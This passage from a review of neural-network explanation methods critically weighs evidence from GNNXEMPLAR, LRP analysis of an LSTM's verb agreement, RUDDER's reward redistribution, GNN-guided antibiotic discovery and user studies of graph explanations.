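This is good evidence because the explanation led to a prediction that could have failed, and it exposed a fault that the test accuracy had not revealed. But the inferred rule is incomplete, since all nine motifs satisfied it and the network didn't treat them alike. The experiment also included no motifs that break the rule, so it doesn't show whether the network would reject them.

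### Rules written from typical examples

Generated graphs are less useful for large networks of people or documents, where nodes have hundreds of features and the same subgraph rarely occurs twice. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GNNXEMPLAR*, describe a class through typical nodes instead:

1. For each node, find the nodes with the most similar embeddings and the same predicted class.
2. Choose a few nodes that appear on many of these lists, so that together they cover as much of the training data as possible. These are the exemplars.
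3. Give a large language model summaries of nodes that an exemplar represents and of others that it doesn't. The language model writes a short program to tell them apart.
4. Run the program, return its mistakes to the language model, and repeat. Finally, translate the program into a sentence.

A node belongs to the class if it satisfies at least one exemplar's rule. On eight datasets, the rules agreed with the GNN's predictions for 78% to 93% of test nodes, compared with 22% to 56% for earlier methods where they produced a usable result.

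The rule for "inactive" users of a question-answering website seemed wrong because it described users surrounded by other inactive users, whereas inactive users in the dataset mostly have links to active ones. When Armgaan and colleagues drew some of these neighbourhoods, they saw that the GNN had labelled the active neighbours inactive too. They concluded that it had wrongly learned that linked users are alike.

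The mistake is real, but the rule doesn't establish its cause. The summaries include the classes that the GNN predicted for a node's neighbours. Those predictions are not inputs to the GNN, so a rule based on them can match its output without describing how it works. Linked users also share much of their graph neighbourhood, and a GNN may give them the same label for that reason alone. A developer could have found the same error by comparing predictions with true labels among the neighbours of inactive users.

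### Does an LSTM find the subject of a verb?

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) examines how an LSTM predicts whether "is" or "are" comes next after "The keys on the table". The network might match the verb with its subject or rely on accidental patterns in its training text. Hao gave an existing LSTM, trained on English Wikipedia, sentences built from fixed templates and applied LRP, with the signal-take-all rule, to the difference between the scores of the two verb forms. If the network matches verbs with subjects, the subject should usually have the largest relevance, positive or negative.

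| Example | Correct verb form | Subject ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The senators laugh | 100% | 65% |
| The mechanic said the manager laughs | 96% | 55% |
| The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84% | 32% |
| The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69% | 16% |
| The farmers smile and swim | 99% | 25% |

The two percentages had a correlation of 0.65 across ten templates, including these five. Hao concluded that the network succeeds by identifying the subject, not by exploiting accidental patterns, except in sentences like the one about the officers, where the other noun seemed to determine the answer. In the last example, the network appeared to copy the number of the first verb, which is also a sound strategy.

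The correlation is weaker support than it looks, because it rests on ten points and falls to about 0.37 without the two templates in which a clause like "that the parents hate" separates subject and verb. Another of Hao's results also counts against his conclusion. When the sentences were in lower case, accuracy on the surgeon template fell from 84% to 65%. Hao suggests that a capital "The" helps indicate which noun is the subject, because it nearly always starts a sentence. If so, the network relies partly on a surface pattern.

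The attributions were more useful for finding a specific fault. In sentences like "The manager the skater admires", the subject had more relevance than the other noun even when the network chose the wrong verb form. Hao traced these errors to the verb "like", which the network favoured over "likes" because "like" can also be a preposition. Excluding sentences with either form, a check that doesn't depend on LRP being right, raised accuracy on that template from 85% to 93%.

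Hao acknowledges that the study could not determine whether the LSTM represents the nested structure of a sentence, because the templates are short and simple. There is also a risk of circularity, since Poerner and colleagues assumed that a network finds the subject and used this to judge attribution methods, while Hao assumed that LRP works and used it to judge the network. Both assumptions need independent support. The earlier arithmetic tests provide some support for LRP, but they used much smaller LSTMs.

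### Moving rewards to the actions that earned them

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards. This is slow when a reward arrives long after the action that earned it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train an LSTM to predict, at every step of an episode, the total reward at the end. Each action then receives the change in the prediction:

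$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

where $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$. Suppose a player picks up a key at step 2 and uses it at step 4 to open a chest worth 10. If the predictions are 1, 6, 6 and 9, starting from 0, the new rewards are 1, 5, 0 and 3. The method adds the missing 1 at the end, so the total is still 10. Because the total for each episode stays the same, the best strategy does too. A poor attribution can slow learning down, but it doesn't change which strategy is best.

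Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered integrated gradients and LRP, but preferred differences because the other two use information from later in the episode, which can make the new rewards vary a lot. Like FIT, differences credit the step where the prediction changes. If the screen shows the key throughout, the LSTM might not use the key in its prediction until the chest opens, and the key would get no credit. To discourage this, the researchers give the LSTM the changes between consecutive states.

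On three artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than standard methods, and its advantage grew with the delay. The tasks were designed to expose the weaknesses of those methods, so the Atari games are a fairer test. Of 52 games, RUDDER learned faster than the same program without it on 32 and slower on 20. It finished with a higher score on 29 and a lower one on 23. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 20 would occur about one time in eight, and one at least as uneven as 29 to 23 about half the time. The gains were considerable on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, for example, the new rewards went to the actions that steered the ball. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards come promptly, since training the LSTM takes extra time.

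Here the test of an attribution is whether it improves learning, which avoids arguments about planted answers and deleted inputs. But this test measures usefulness rather than faithfulness, because an attribution that misdescribed the LSTM could still speed up learning if it happened to reward the right actions.

### A new class of antibiotics

The best-known discovery linked to graph explanations is a class of antibiotics that Wong, Collins and colleagues found in 2023. Nature's *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023) summarises the work. The researchers tested how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus* and how toxic they were to three types of human cell. They trained GNNs on the results and used them to make predictions for 12,076,365 other compounds. They then kept the 3,646 compounds that had high predicted activity and low predicted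 toxicity, and were also novel and suitable as drugs.

For 380 of these, they searched for the substructure behind the prediction, which they called the rationale. The search repeatedly removes atoms and bonds and checks whether the rest still accounts for a large part of the score. It therefore looks for a sufficient substructure, much as SubgraphX looks for a high-scoring one. After testing this subset in the laboratory, they focused on a rationale shared by two compounds. Both compounds worked against drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, and one reduced MRSA levels in two mouse models.

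It is hard to say how much the explanations added. The predictions and filters had already discarded 99.97% of the candidates, and laboratory tests established which compounds worked. Collins's laboratory had also discovered an earlier antibiotic candidate, halicin, with a GNN before it developed this method of explanation. The rationales contributed a way to group promising compounds into structural classes, which is valuable because a chemist can make and test variants of a class.

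A simpler method, such as searching for substructures common among the highest-scoring compounds, might have found the same class. To measure the benefit of the rationales, researchers would have to test compounds chosen with them against an equal number chosen without them. The summary in Nature doesn't report such a comparison. Lynn Silver, an outside expert quoted there, compares the system with random screening, but that comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the explanations from that of the predictions.

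The rationale also didn't explain how the compounds kill bacteria, because the models contain no information about mechanisms. Other experiments indicated that the compounds disrupt the energy supply across the bacterial membrane. According to the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, the nonprofit Phare Bio planned to study their chemical properties and possible clinical use.

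### Do people decide better with explanations?

There is little controlled evidence that explainers help people to trust, correct or use a network, though their developers often say they do. Most user studies of graph explanations measure which explanation people prefer. In the study by Armgaan and colleagues, 60 participants compared written rules with drawings of subgraphs and chose the text in 200 of 300 cases. The preference was weakest for a small, simple subgraph, so it may depend on how cluttered the drawing is. Machine learning researchers and practitioners, three quarters of them academics, rated *GraphXAIN* (2024), a method that turns graph explanations into stories, on understanding, trust and convincingness. A convincing story about a wrong explanation could score well on all three.

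Other studies come closer to testing understanding but still rely on opinion. In *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021), people rated how well a subgraph reproduced the network's prediction. In *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), participants chose the best explanation of why a film review was positive or negative. The instructions asked for the rational cause of the sentence's sentiment, so the answers measure plausibility and don't show what the network did.

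Evidence on debugging is no stronger. Five GNN researchers each tried CorGIE, a tool for inspecting a network's embeddings, for about half an hour after a 40-minute introduction. They were very positive about it, but *Visualizing Graph Neural Networks with CorGIE* (2021) calls the evidence preliminary, and the study had no comparison group working without the tool. *Declarative Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) presents SliceGXQ, which lets a user query a fraud detector layer by layer, change the model and compare its performance before and after. The paper shows how this can be done, but not that people who use SliceGXQ find more faults. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) suggests that medical experts could report absurd chemical bonds in an explanation so that developers can correct the model. This would help only if the explanation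 is faithful to the model, because otherwise the absurd bond might be the explainer's error.

A proper test would give developers several networks, some with known faults like the one in the House-X network. One group would see only predictions, another would also see explanations, and a third would see random subgraphs presented as explanations. The third group is needed because any highlighted subgraph might make people look more carefully or trust a faulty network. The test should also include plenty of wrong predictions, which the explainers in *GraphFramEx* handled worse than correct ones.
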